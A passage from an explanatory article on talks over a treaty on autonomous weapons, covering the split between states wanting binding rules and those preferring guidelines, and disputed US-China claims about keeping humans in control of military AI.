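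India, which supports the American preference for guidelines, worries that rules could hold back legitimate research and stigmatise the technology. It also notes that states face different threats. A country with a hostile neighbour may reasonably fear that it would keep its promise while the neighbour updated its drones.

The states seeking a treaty answer that governments wrote existing laws without automated targeting in mind. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and said another round of discussion wouldn't resolve the remaining issues. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, argues that armies are already using the technology and that delay puts civilians at risk.

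These states could write a treaty elsewhere and let others join later, as governments did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving the talks, because a separate treaty might leave out the countries that matter most. The risk is serious, since neither Russia nor the United States would be likely to join. But if the talks stay where they are, either country can use the consensus rule to remove whatever it doesn't want inspected.

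### What the United States and China said

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. By contrast, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their published accounts.

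Bessent's wording would leave inspectors with little to check, even if it were put in writing. A commander who activates the village robot and then loses contact with it has been "involved" in a military decision, and so has an operator who studies the farmer's picture and refuses to fire.
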